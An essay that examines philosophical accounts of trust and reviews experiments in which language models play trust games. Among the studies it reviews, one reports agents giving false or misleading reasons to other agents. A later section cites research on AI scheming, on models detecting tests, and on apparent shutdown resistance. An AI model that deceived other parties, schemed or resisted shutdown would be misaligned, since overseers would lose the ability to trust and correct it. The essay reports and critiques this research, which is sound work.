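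But a robot could act on such a message without having the thought, because an engineer could connect messages about Unit 7 to Unit 7's own controls. Buechner accepts that programmers can write such instructions but objects that they can't foresee every situation in which a program would need them. They may not have to, because a single general rule, that this machine must plan around whatever is true of Unit 7, would cover many situations that nobody had thought of.

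His argument about the word "now" has a similar weakness. He imagines giving a program the equation "now = 3:05 PM", which it would still be using two hours later. He says changing this to "now = the current time" doesn't help, because "current" means the same as "now". But a program doesn't need a definition of "now" if it reads a clock whenever it acts.

Buechner can reply that such a robot only behaves as if it understood "I". He thinks a program that prints "I am here to help you" might as well print "##" in place of "I". In his view, the program lacks the kind of self that people have, one that is part of every conscious experience, so that a person who feels pain never has to work out whose pain it is. The dispute is then about consciousness, and better behaviour by the robot won't settle it.

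Most of the argument depends on step 4, and Buechner leaves its proof to a forthcoming book. In the article, he says simulating something requires a detailed and accurate account of it, which nobody has for the self. This shows at most that nobody can simulate a self yet. It may not even show that, since engineers have trained language models to write grammatical English without a complete theory of English grammar. He also cites Hilary Putnam's argument that there can be no computational account of human understanding. Buechner says philosophers have accepted this argument, but many still defend computational theories of the mind.

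Step 2 is doubtful even if step 4 is true. Buechner allows, at least for the sake of argument, that a program might have beliefs without knowing that they were its own. It may be able to have normative expectations in the same way. Buechner seems to rule this out because, on his definition, someone with a normative expectation believes that it is the right expectation *for her* to have. But a meteorologist who puts the chance of rain at 70% may also believe that this is the right expectation for her to have, and she isn't holding the sky to anything. If a normative expectation is instead about what the *other* agent ought to do, the trustor may not need to think about herself. People can expect a judge to be honest without being involved in the case. Daniel does have to think about himself to feel that Martin let *him* down, so step 2 is more plausible as a claim about resentment.

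Buechner recognizes that his opponents may reject step 2, so he also offers a revised account of trust, which adds that trustors must trust themselves. They must meet the same five conditions with themselves as the trustee. He reasons that people change, so they have to count on their future selves to do what they now think right. He also thinks they couldn't understand what makes others worthy of trust without knowing what it is to be worthy of their own trust.

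A reviewer of the article objected that someone who is unfit to drive can distrust herself and still trust another person to drive. Buechner replied that she still trusts herself to recognise when she shouldn't drive. This is a fair answer about the driver, but a weaker one about a man with dementia who leaves every decision to his wife because he no longer trusts his judgement about anything. It is also hard to see how a baby could meet the five conditions towards herself.

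### Trust before promises

Young children are a problem for normative accounts of trust in general. Baier insisted that any adequate account must cover children's trust in their caregivers. Nguyen describes his toddler, who eats whatever his father hands him and has presumably never considered whether his father has a commitment to feed him properly. If the boy trusts his father, then trust doesn't require an understanding of norms, and a machine might not need one either.

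One reply is that the youngest children don't really trust. Lloyd Carr, in *Trust: an analysis of some aspects*, adopts Buechner and Tavani's definition, which limits trust to agents that can act on their own initiative, such as by deciding to trust someone or withdrawing that trust. This excludes newborn babies, along with house plants and a "dedicated robot" that depends on its user for repairs. Carr says he is analysing only one form of trust, so babies may have another. But a baby, unlike a house plant, soon learns to settle for one person and not for another, and it would be odd if she began to trust only when she could decide to.

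A defender of normative accounts could also look for simple normative expectations in babies. Nickel quotes a survey of research that links infants' anger with their attempts to master their physical surroundings. He thinks adults who are angry at a car that won't start feel entitled to have it start. Perhaps babies also have a basic sense of entitlement, long before they understand promises. However, a baby who screams because a toy is out of reach may want the toy without feeling entitled to it.

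A more promising reply is that the norm can exist even if the baby doesn't know about it. If a father leaves his baby alone all day, a neighbour can fairly say that he has betrayed the baby's trust, although the baby can't accuse him. On this view, trust requires that a charge of betrayal would be fair, even if the one who trusts couldn't make it.

This reply makes a stronger case that babies can trust than that machines can. A father owes his baby care because she needs it and suffers without it. If the haulier leaves the robot waiting, he has wronged the farm, but few people would say that he has wronged the robot. So the case of babies may show that a trustor needn't understand norms, but it doesn't show that something can trust even if nobody can wrong it.

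### Trust as not questioning

Nguyen thinks his toddler does trust him, and that this trust consists of accepting the food without question. He argues that one form of trust has nothing to do with commitments or good will. In this sense, trusting someone or something to do a thing means having an attitude of not questioning that it will happen.

His most persuasive example is a car accident. Another driver lost control on a narrow country road and hit him head-on, and afterwards he no longer trusted other drivers. He still relied on them as much as before, and his opinion of the average driver's good will hadn't changed. But he could no longer drive without worrying about them. A sceptic could say he had developed a fear of driving rather than lost trust. Even so, something that people call trust disappeared while his opinion of other drivers stayed the same.

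On this account, the trusted thing doesn't have to be a person, so a climber can trust her rope. A beginner may know that modern ropes don't break in normal use and still worry about hers halfway up the wall. Nguyen describes a training method in which the beginner jumps off repeatedly, from a little higher each time, until falling bores her. She relied on the rope from the start, but she trusts it only when she has stopped thinking about it and can concentrate on the climb.

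Nguyen models this attitude on Holton's account of willpower, in which a resolution is an intention together with a second intention not to be talked out of the first. Trust likewise has two levels. The climber is disposed to accept immediately that the rope will hold, and also to brush aside doubts. She would ignore a slight scuff but look again if she saw a deep cut. Someone who distrusts a rope is disposed to keep questioning it. Someone with neither disposition just reacts to whatever she notices, as walkers do on most hiking paths. He thinks people need such trust because they can't keep checking everything they depend on.

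Viehoff mentions an objection from Gordon that some people seem to trust others while monitoring them. For example, a shop owner who has never doubted her cashier may count the till every night because her insurer requires it. Nguyen could answer that she is checking the money, not questioning the cashier. This answer is harder to give for a mother who trusts the babysitter but keeps looking at the camera. However, Nguyen claims only to describe one form of trust, so he can allow that the mother trusts the babysitter in some other sense.

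### Does a program trust an input that it never checks?

Programs constantly use data without checking it. In a footnote, Nguyen mentions a computer subsystem that uses a number from another system directly in its own calculations. His example illustrates what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a tight linkage, which is efficient but lets errors spread. He doesn't say whether the subsystem trusts the other system.

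Ferrario and colleagues come closer to saying that a program could trust. Viehoff quotes their definition of "simple trust", on which X trusts Y if X is willing to rely on Y for some goal and plans to do so without deliberately seeking more information about what Y can do. A program that could plan and had a goal might meet this definition. On Nguyen's account, the program would also need a disposition to turn questions aside.

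The harvesting robot could come in three versions, each with a sensor that measures how damp the grain is. The first has no way of checking the sensor and acts on every reading. The second compares each reading with one from a spare sensor. The third also has a spare, but it stops comparing after 200 matches in a row. It then ignores small oddities and resumes comparing only if a reading jumps by more than ten points.

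The first robot accepts every reading, but it can't turn questions aside because none ever arise. A pocket calculator doesn't trust the person pressing its keys, for the same reason. The second robot behaves like someone who distrusts the sensor. The third can question the sensor but has stopped, and it needs a strong reason to start again. It can use the time it saves for something else, which is the benefit Nguyen thinks trust is for. So on his account, only a system able to question seems able to trust, but such a system is easy to build.

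The toddler is an awkward case for this interpretation, because he has never questioned his father's food either. But he could start to, and after a spoonful of mustard he might inspect the next spoonful before eating it. The first robot would keep accepting readings, however bad, until an engineer changed it.

If the third robot trusts its sensor, a weather program could trust its barometer, even though it trusts nothing about the weather. Many people would take this as a reason to reject Nguyen's account, or at least to apply it more strictly. He describes trust as a disposition against *deliberating* about whether something will do its job, and comparing two numbers is hardly deliberation. A stricter version might require a system to be able to consider whether a source is reliable, weigh reasons on both sides and then treat the question as settled. The third robot can't do this, because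 it only switches a routine off and on.

### Can a rope betray a climber?

Nguyen agrees with Baier that betrayal is a sign of trust, so he needs to explain how an object could betray anyone. He quotes Betty Berzon, who recalled that being betrayed by the ground during an earthquake felt like "the ultimate treachery". He suggests that when people trust something, they make it part of how they think and act, as they do with their own hands and memory. If it fails, they feel alienated from something they had treated almost as part of themselves. He regards this alienation as a kind of betrayal, or something very close to it.

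This would explain why people react more sharply when their car's steering fails than when a shelf collapses, although they relied on both. It also raises a difficulty for accounts based on commitment. Nguyen depends on his university's payroll staff, and he says if they failed him, he might be furious but wouldn't feel betrayed. If he is right, breaking a commitment to someone who relied on it doesn't always betray them.

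Sanford Goldberg suggests that people who feel betrayed by a phone are really blaming the company that made it. But a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope wants to know how worn it is, not whether the manufacturer meant well. People also trust the ground to hold them, and it has no designer to blame if it gives way.

A stronger objection is that the shock of an earthquake doesn't need a norm to explain it. People take the ground for granted, so they are shocked when it moves, but they don't think it should have behaved better. Nguyen partly accepts this. He doesn't claim that objects deserve moral criticism, but he says that even if "betrayal" is a metaphor here, it describes something worse than disappointment. Nickel's notion of entitlement offers a middle position, since people can think that a car is *supposed* to start without thinking that it has wronged them when it doesn't.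 In a later account that Viehoff describes, Nickel says that people can have normative expectations of a medical AI system but should direct any blame at its designer.

If the third robot's sensor began to produce nonsense, the robot could detect the fault, ignore the readings and switch to the spare. A woman whose memory is failing also finds substitutes, such as lists and alarms, but she is distressed because she is losing something she regarded as part of herself. To be betrayed in Nguyen's sense, the robot would have to regard the sensor as part of itself, and listing it among its components would not be enough.

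## What do experiments with language models show?

Researchers can ask a language model whether it trusts someone, or give it a partner, some imaginary money and a choice, and see what it does. Several groups have done both, usually with the trust game, in which a sender risks money on a stranger who may return some of it. As with people, sending money doesn't prove trust. Prior knowledge of the game is also a much bigger problem with language models than with people, because the models' training text almost certainly includes descriptions of the game and of how people play it.

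### Giving a model ten dollars

Most later experiments start from one by Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* They had GPT-4, several versions of GPT-3.5 and some smaller open models play the sender. The sender has $10, and her partner receives three times whatever she sends. The models played as 53 invented characters, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background.

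A model could send money at random, so Xie and colleagues also had it write out its beliefs, desires and intentions before deciding. They counted a model as showing trust behaviour if it sent some money, but no more than it had, and its written reasons explained the amount. One of GPT-4's characters said it strongly believed in human goodness and sent all $10. Another, an analyst, noted that he knew nothing about the other player and sent $5. Most of the models met this standard.

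To test whether the models expected anything back, Xie and colleagues compared this game with one in which the partner can't return money. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 when the partner could return money and $6.30 when it couldn't. People in an earlier study sent $6.00 and $3.60. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 anticipates repayment as people do, because the difference was statistically significant. But people sent 40% less when repayment was impossible, while GPT-4 sent only 9% less. Generosity could explain most of what GPT-4 sent, without any trust in the partner.

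GPT-4 responded to risk by relying on its partner more often when the stated chance of cooperation was higher. Smaller models, such as Vicuna-13b, often did not. When GPT-4 played several rounds with the same partner, the share of the money that the partner returned was generally stable from round to round in 14 of 16 pairs, compared with 9 of 16 for GPT-3.5. Most models sent more money to humans than to other programs. Telling models not to trust the other player changed their behaviour more reliably than telling them to trust.

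### What later trust games changed

Xie and colleagues' argument depends on a model's written reasons being connected to its choice. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), which reports a similar game about contributing to a shared fund, argues that a model's written reasoning does not reliably explain what it does. A model might write that it has faith in people and then send $10 for some other reason.

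Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested whether a model's stated beliefs predict its choices in a trust game. They asked two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 how various traits affect the amount a player sends, then had the same models play 50 characters with different traits. If the models acted on their stated beliefs, the predicted and actual rankings should have matched. The median correlation ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. All three models correctly predicted how a character's openness to experience would affect the amount sent, but their predictions about education were wrong more often than right. Explaining the game before asking for predictions did not improve them.

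A language model can plausibly describe the beliefs of the character it is playing and still not act on them. People also misjudge how they will behave, and we don't treat a person's account of her motives as proof that she trusted someone.

In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) tested whether models send money without being given a character to play. Between November 2023 and January 2024, they typed the game into the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard. The models sent well over zero, and in a single round they sent money much as human players do. Xie and colleagues' main result therefore did not depend on the 53 characters.

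However, telling a model to play a selfish or an unselfish person changed behaviour more than switching the model or the version of the game did. How the models responded to their partner's moves, or to a change in the rules, seemed random. The second finding counts more against the claim that the models trust, because Daniel's trust in Martin is a response to Martin, and a sender who ignores what her partner does is hardly trusting him. The experiment had its own weaknesses, though. Each model played against itself, with up to 30 games in one request, and the human players were 82 women from a study of testosterone.

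### Do a model's answers agree with its behaviour?

In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried to create trust between two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3) and then measured it in three ways. In some trials, the trustee made friendly conversation for three turns. In others, the researchers supplied a friendly conversation they had written, or told the trustor in its instructions that the two had worked together for a long time.

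The first measure was an 18-item questionnaire that psychologists use with couples, which covers, for example, whether the other person is dependable. The second was a set of investment games with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. For the third, the trustee tried to change the trustor's mind, either about a disputed question, such as whether the moon has an atmosphere, or about which of two politicians had done more good.

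After a friendly conversation, GPT-4o and Gemini reported much more faith in the other model, while DeepSeek's answers hardly changed. Buyl and colleagues suspect sycophancy, because the trustee itself was asking the questions. In the investment games, the friendly conversation and the instructions mostly increased investment with Gemini, but reduced it with DeepSeek when the stakes were high.

All the methods made the models easier to persuade, even though the trustee used the same argument each time. This seems to fit Karen Jones's idea that trust changes how someone interprets evidence. But friendly conversation may instead make a model more agreeable towards everyone. To test this, the researchers could have a stranger present the argument after the same conversation. If the stranger were just as persuasive, the conversation would not have produced trust in the trustee.

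Buyl and colleagues then compared about two dozen versions of their methods to see whether those that raised one score also raised the others. The scores on different parts of the questionnaire rose and fell together, as did the two persuasion scores. But the correlations between the questionnaire, investment and persuasion scores were either weak or strongly negative. Friendly conversation combined with instructions to trust worked best for persuasion and worst for investment.

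If a single attitude lay behind all three measures, anything that strengthened it should have raised all three scores. Trust is usually limited to particular things. A woman may believe everything her brother tells her about astronomy and never lend him money. This would explain a weak correlation between the measures, but not why making a model more trusting in one respect would make it less trusting in another. The result mainly shows that researchers can't find out whether a model will rely on another by asking it, though each measure may still be useful.

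### How models judge people

In *The collaborative mind*, the robot trusted anyone with enough successes in its memory. Language models can use much richer information. In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) gave five models from OpenAI and Google descriptions of people who were high or low in competence, benevolence and integrity. The models rated a manager, decided how much to lend a business owner or donate to a charity's founder, and chose how long to travel with a guide or leave children with a babysitter. Lerman and Dover ran 43,200 simulations and put the same scenarios to 1,000 people.

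Both the models and the human participants generally gave better ratings to people with better qualities, but the effect was larger for the models. The models rated a competent manager 3.58 points higher than an incompetent one, while the human participants rated the competent manager 1.57 points higher. For the babysitter, the correlation between perceived competence and the hours of childcare was 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for the human participants. For donations, the three qualities and the person's age, sex and religion together explained almost none of the variation among the human participants.

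The models also kept the three qualities more separate than people did. People who thought someone was competent tended to think he was kind and honest too, which psychologists call a halo effect. If trust consists of separate beliefs about ability and willingness, as Castelfranchi and Falcone's list suggests, the models were closer to the theory than the people were. This makes the list a doubtful test of whether a machine trusts. The halo effect fits Karen Jones's account better, because seeing someone in a good light affects one's beliefs about him in general.

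Lerman and Dover call what they measured "emulated trust" and compare it to a fixed calculation based on the words in the description. Most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to men than to women, though gender should not have mattered. The researchers also asked about the person's qualities and the decision in the same session, which may have made the two answers agree more closely.

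In *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and three other models to assess trust between two people. They gave the models a definition of trust based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory and a series of conversations between a professor and a prospective doctoral student. When the student missed a second deadline without asking for help, GPT-4o's assessment was that the professor's trust in the student's competence had become fragile, but that both still wanted to improve things. The assessment also included a request for a clear methodology that the professor hadn't made.

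This small pilot study covered one invented relationship and gave the models the theory they were supposed to apply. It suggests that a model can use socio-cognitive concepts to describe trust, but describing trust doesn't require trusting anyone. A marriage counsellor, for example, can describe how far a husband trusts his wife without trusting either of them.

### Agents with secrets to keep

Companies now give language models access to people's messages and calendars, so the models have to deal with other agents in less artificial situations. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) treats delegating a task to an AI agent as a voluntary risk based on beliefs about its behaviour, "with or without consciousness". The study uses the trust game to measure how trustworthy a model expects others to be before it knows anything about them. This expectation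 is a forecast, so by itself it could show trust only in Gambetta's sense.

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had agents decide what to tell one another. Four employees of an imaginary company each have an agent arrange the next round of work for them. One of two data scientists, Alice or Carol, must work with Bob. Their agents learn from private messages that both women want to avoid him because he has repeatedly harassed colleagues. Another agent keeps asking for the real reason neither will take the job. Alice's agent can tell the truth, protect her secret or get her the other job, but it can hardly do all three.

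Taraz and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their main analysis covers 140 agents built on seven models whose reasoning they could read. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of the 135 gave false or misleading reasons. Whether the agents revealed the secret depended largely on their instructions:

| Instruction about private information | Agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob |
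|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Do not reveal what the employee shared privately | 29% |
| A stronger and more specific version | 1% |

The agents that revealed the secret probably didn't do so out of trust, though telling someone a secret is often a sign of it. Most of those that revealed it under the middle instruction did so in a channel that Bob could read. The ones whose reasoning the researchers examined revealed it because of a deadline, a coin flip, a manager's ruling or a direct question. Unlike someone who confides in a friend, they gave way to the procedure rather than choosing whom to tell.

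The agents also had to decide whether to rely on what others offered. Thirty-one of the 180 agents representing Alice or Carol promised the other a favour, such as help with a review. The other agent mentioned the offer as a reason for taking the job with Bob in only one run. Perhaps the agents did not believe the promises, or perhaps no favour was worth working with a man who harasses people. Taraz and colleagues also saw agents doubting one another's stated motives. But they set out to measure deception, disclosure and whether the work got done, so their results don't show whether these doubts made agents rely less on each other.

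### Does calling it trust make it trust?

Taraz and colleagues describe agents as reasoning about whether to trust one another. In an appendix, they defend this wording by arguing that psychological words are useful for prediction. If we assume from the first half of a run that Alice's agent is trying to avoid Bob, we can predict the second half much better than without that assumption. They cite Dennett's example of a chess player who predicts a computer's moves in the same way, and say they are making no claim about the agents' mental states.

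They are responding to critics such as Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, who wrote *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). That paper compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were excited by what the apes seemed to say, until the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his sessions with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

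Summerfield and colleagues argue that AI researchers make a similar mistake when they describe a behaviour with a psychological word and then treat the word as a finding. One study they cite found that models could tell whether a transcript came from a test, and concluded that models often know when they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can learn to tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's ability to recognise a professor's trust in a student would not show that GPT-4o itself trusts people.

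The objection also applies to the trust game. Xie and colleagues defined trust behaviour as sending money for intelligible reasons, found that models did this, and called it "agent trust". The term is harmless as a name for the behaviour, but the behaviour does not show that a model has the attitude Daniel has towards Martin.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Summerfield and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to treat a state as a belief or a goal if it plays the same role. Taraz and colleagues accept that it is often hard to establish whether an agent holds a particular belief at a given moment. But their defence works better for "goal" than for "trust". If we say that Alice's agent wants to avoid Bob, we can predict behaviour that would otherwise be puzzling. If we already know how generous a model is, and that it gives its partner a 60% chance of cooperating, adding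 that it trusts that partner may not help us predict anything else. Williamson made this complaint about economists. To answer it, researchers would have to find something they can predict from trust but not from a forecast.

### Four explanations of the same ten dollars

When a model sends money to a stranger, it may be imitating human writing, playing a part, calculating, or acting on an attitude of its own.

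If a language model is imitating human writing, it should behave most like people in situations that people have often described. If it behaved just as consistently in a disguised trust game with unfamiliar rules, that would be evidence against this explanation. Lerman and Dover added four other scenarios partly because they worried that the models had learned the manager scenario from research papers. The models still responded to people's qualities, but people have written plenty about babysitters and loans too. GPT-4 gave $6.30, compared with $3.60 for people, so it wasn't just repeating the published averages, but it may still have been imitating the way generous people write.

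The role-play explanation is that how much a model sends depends on the character it is playing. Ou and colleagues' results support this, since one word about selfishness made more difference than which company had made the model. A tendency that persisted across every character would count against this explanation. Even the selfish characters sent something. That might be such a tendency, or it might only show that the models had a mild idea of selfishness.

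A calculating model decides how much to send based on the odds and the payoffs. If it wanted only to maximise its own money, it would send nothing when nothing could come back. GPT-4 still sent money, so it was not calculating in this sense. But it might also value its partner's money. Each dollar sent becomes three, so a model that valued its partner's dollars more than a third as much as its own would gain by sending. It should then have sent all $10, unless it valued each extra dollar for its partner less than the one before. A better way to rule out calculation would be to find a model that made different choices when the odds and everyone's payoffs were the same.

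The remaining possibility is that the model has an attitude towards its partner. If so, the model should respond to what the partner does, and the attitude should show in more than one kind of behaviour. Ou and colleagues found seemingly random responses, and Buyl and colleagues found conflicting measures. Both results count against this possibility. But these studies used models from 2023 to early 2025, and companies have released much more capable ones since.

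Some of these explanations can be true together. Children learn how to treat strangers partly by copying their parents, and we don't conclude that they never trust anyone. Daniel plays the part of a good colleague at work and also trusts Martin. So showing that a model learned its behaviour from human writing would not prove that it lacked an attitude. That would require showing that nothing in the model functions as an attitude does in people.

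### The same odds from a person and a lottery

A pure forecaster should treat a person and a lottery alike if the odds and payoffs are the same. Xie and colleagues made a similar comparison by offering a language model a choice between a fixed sum and a 46% chance of something better. The outcome depended on another player in one version and on a lottery in the other.

| | Relied on the person | Took the gamble |
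|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 29% |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 21% |

This is the best evidence so far that a model's choice about a person can involve more than a forecast. But the version with a person differed in other ways. It described the choice as trusting the other player, and that player could gain from it. A model that responded to the word "trust", or that tended to be generous, would have chosen the person for those reasons.

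Xie and colleagues also used a pair of games that would make a fairer comparison. In both, each player gets $10 if the first player refuses the risk. If she accepts, either both get $15, or she gets $8 and the other player gets $22. The other player decides the outcome in one game, and chance decides it in the other. Someone who cared only about her own average winnings would accept in either game whenever the probability of the $15 outcome was above 2/7, or about 29%. They used these games to study how models respond to risk. Comparing a model's choices in the two games, with the same wording in both, would show whether who or what decides the outcome affects those choices.

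A difference in either direction would count against pure forecasting. People sometimes demand better odds from a person because they dislike betrayal, and sometimes accept worse odds to avoid insulting anyone. But a model could have learned either pattern from human writing, so the test is better at ruling out pure forecasting than at ruling out imitation.

### A breach that leaves the forecast unchanged

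A second test would examine how a model responds when a partner lets it down. In the repeated trust games, a low return was also evidence that the partner would return little again, so a model that then sent less might have been updating a forecast, reacting to a breach, or both. To separate these, researchers would need a breach that left the forecast unchanged.

Suppose an agent built on a language model has used two hauliers, each of whom has made 27 of 31 deliveries. One missed his latest delivery because a flood had closed the road. The other promised to come and then took a better-paid job. Researchers tell the agent that the better-paid work is no longer available and that each haulier now has an 87% chance of coming next time. They check that the agent's own estimates agree, then ask it to choose one haulier. They repeat the test many times, swapping the names and order.

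An agent that only forecasts should choose each haulier about half the time. If it consistently prefers the one caught by the flood, or asks the other for an explanation before booking him, it is responding to the broken promise and not just to the risk. The researchers would also need a comparison case in which two machines failed for different reasons, because the agent might just prefer the story with fewer unpleasant words.

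A positive result would be evidence of something like a normative expectation, although a system that only imitated one could produce the same result. A negative result would be harder to explain away, and would suggest that this agent treated a broken promise only as a reason to revise its predictions.

### Rewording the question

An attitude towards the haulier should stay the same when the wording changes in ways that have nothing to do with him. The existing results are discouraging. Most of the models in Xie and colleagues' experiment sent a different amount when asked to reason step by step, although GPT-4's amount changed by only two cents. Lerman and Dover accept that other wordings might have changed their results somewhat, and recommend that future studies vary the wording systematically.

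People aren't perfectly stable either, so it would be unfair to demand that of models. Students in a study by Dunning and colleagues were much more willing to take a risk when they moved first than when both players moved at once, even though the payoffs were identical. They may have had a reason, since a partner who moves second is responding to an act of trust. Researchers should therefore vary details that give nobody a reason to trust more or less, such as the order of the options or whether the money is in dollars or points, and compare how much models' and people's choices change.

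Researchers should also change the story they give the model. Summerfield and colleagues suggest this for experiments in which a model seems to resist being shut down while it is working on a task. They would give the model equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend, and see whether it wavers in the same way. A similar test for trust would keep the numbers from the trust game but describe the partner as a machine that sometimes returns coins. If the model's choices and explanations stayed the same, it would be hard to argue that they expressed trust in a person.

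### Looking inside the model

The last test would look for something inside the model that drives the choice. Researchers could record the model's internal activity while it decides whether to rely on a person and whether to enter a lottery with the same odds, and find a pattern that distinguishes the two. They would then strengthen or weaken that pattern, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotion vectors. If this changed how often the model relied on people, but not how often it gambled or what probabilities it stated, the pattern would serve part of the function that trust is supposed to serve.

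The controls would matter as much as the result. To count as trust in the haulier, the pattern would have to make the model treat him differently from another haulier with the same record. If it made the model rely on everyone, it might represent generosity or a taste for risk. A pattern that made the model write warmly about him but book him no more often would affect only the model's tone.

Sofroniew and colleagues' main steering experiments were not about relying on others. *The AI in the Mirror* mentions work by He and colleagues that uses patterns of attention inside models to assess trustworthiness in groups of agents. Attention here is how a model gives more weight to some parts of its input than to others. An agent may give another agent's messages a lot of weight because it trusts that agent or because it is checking the messages for mistakes.
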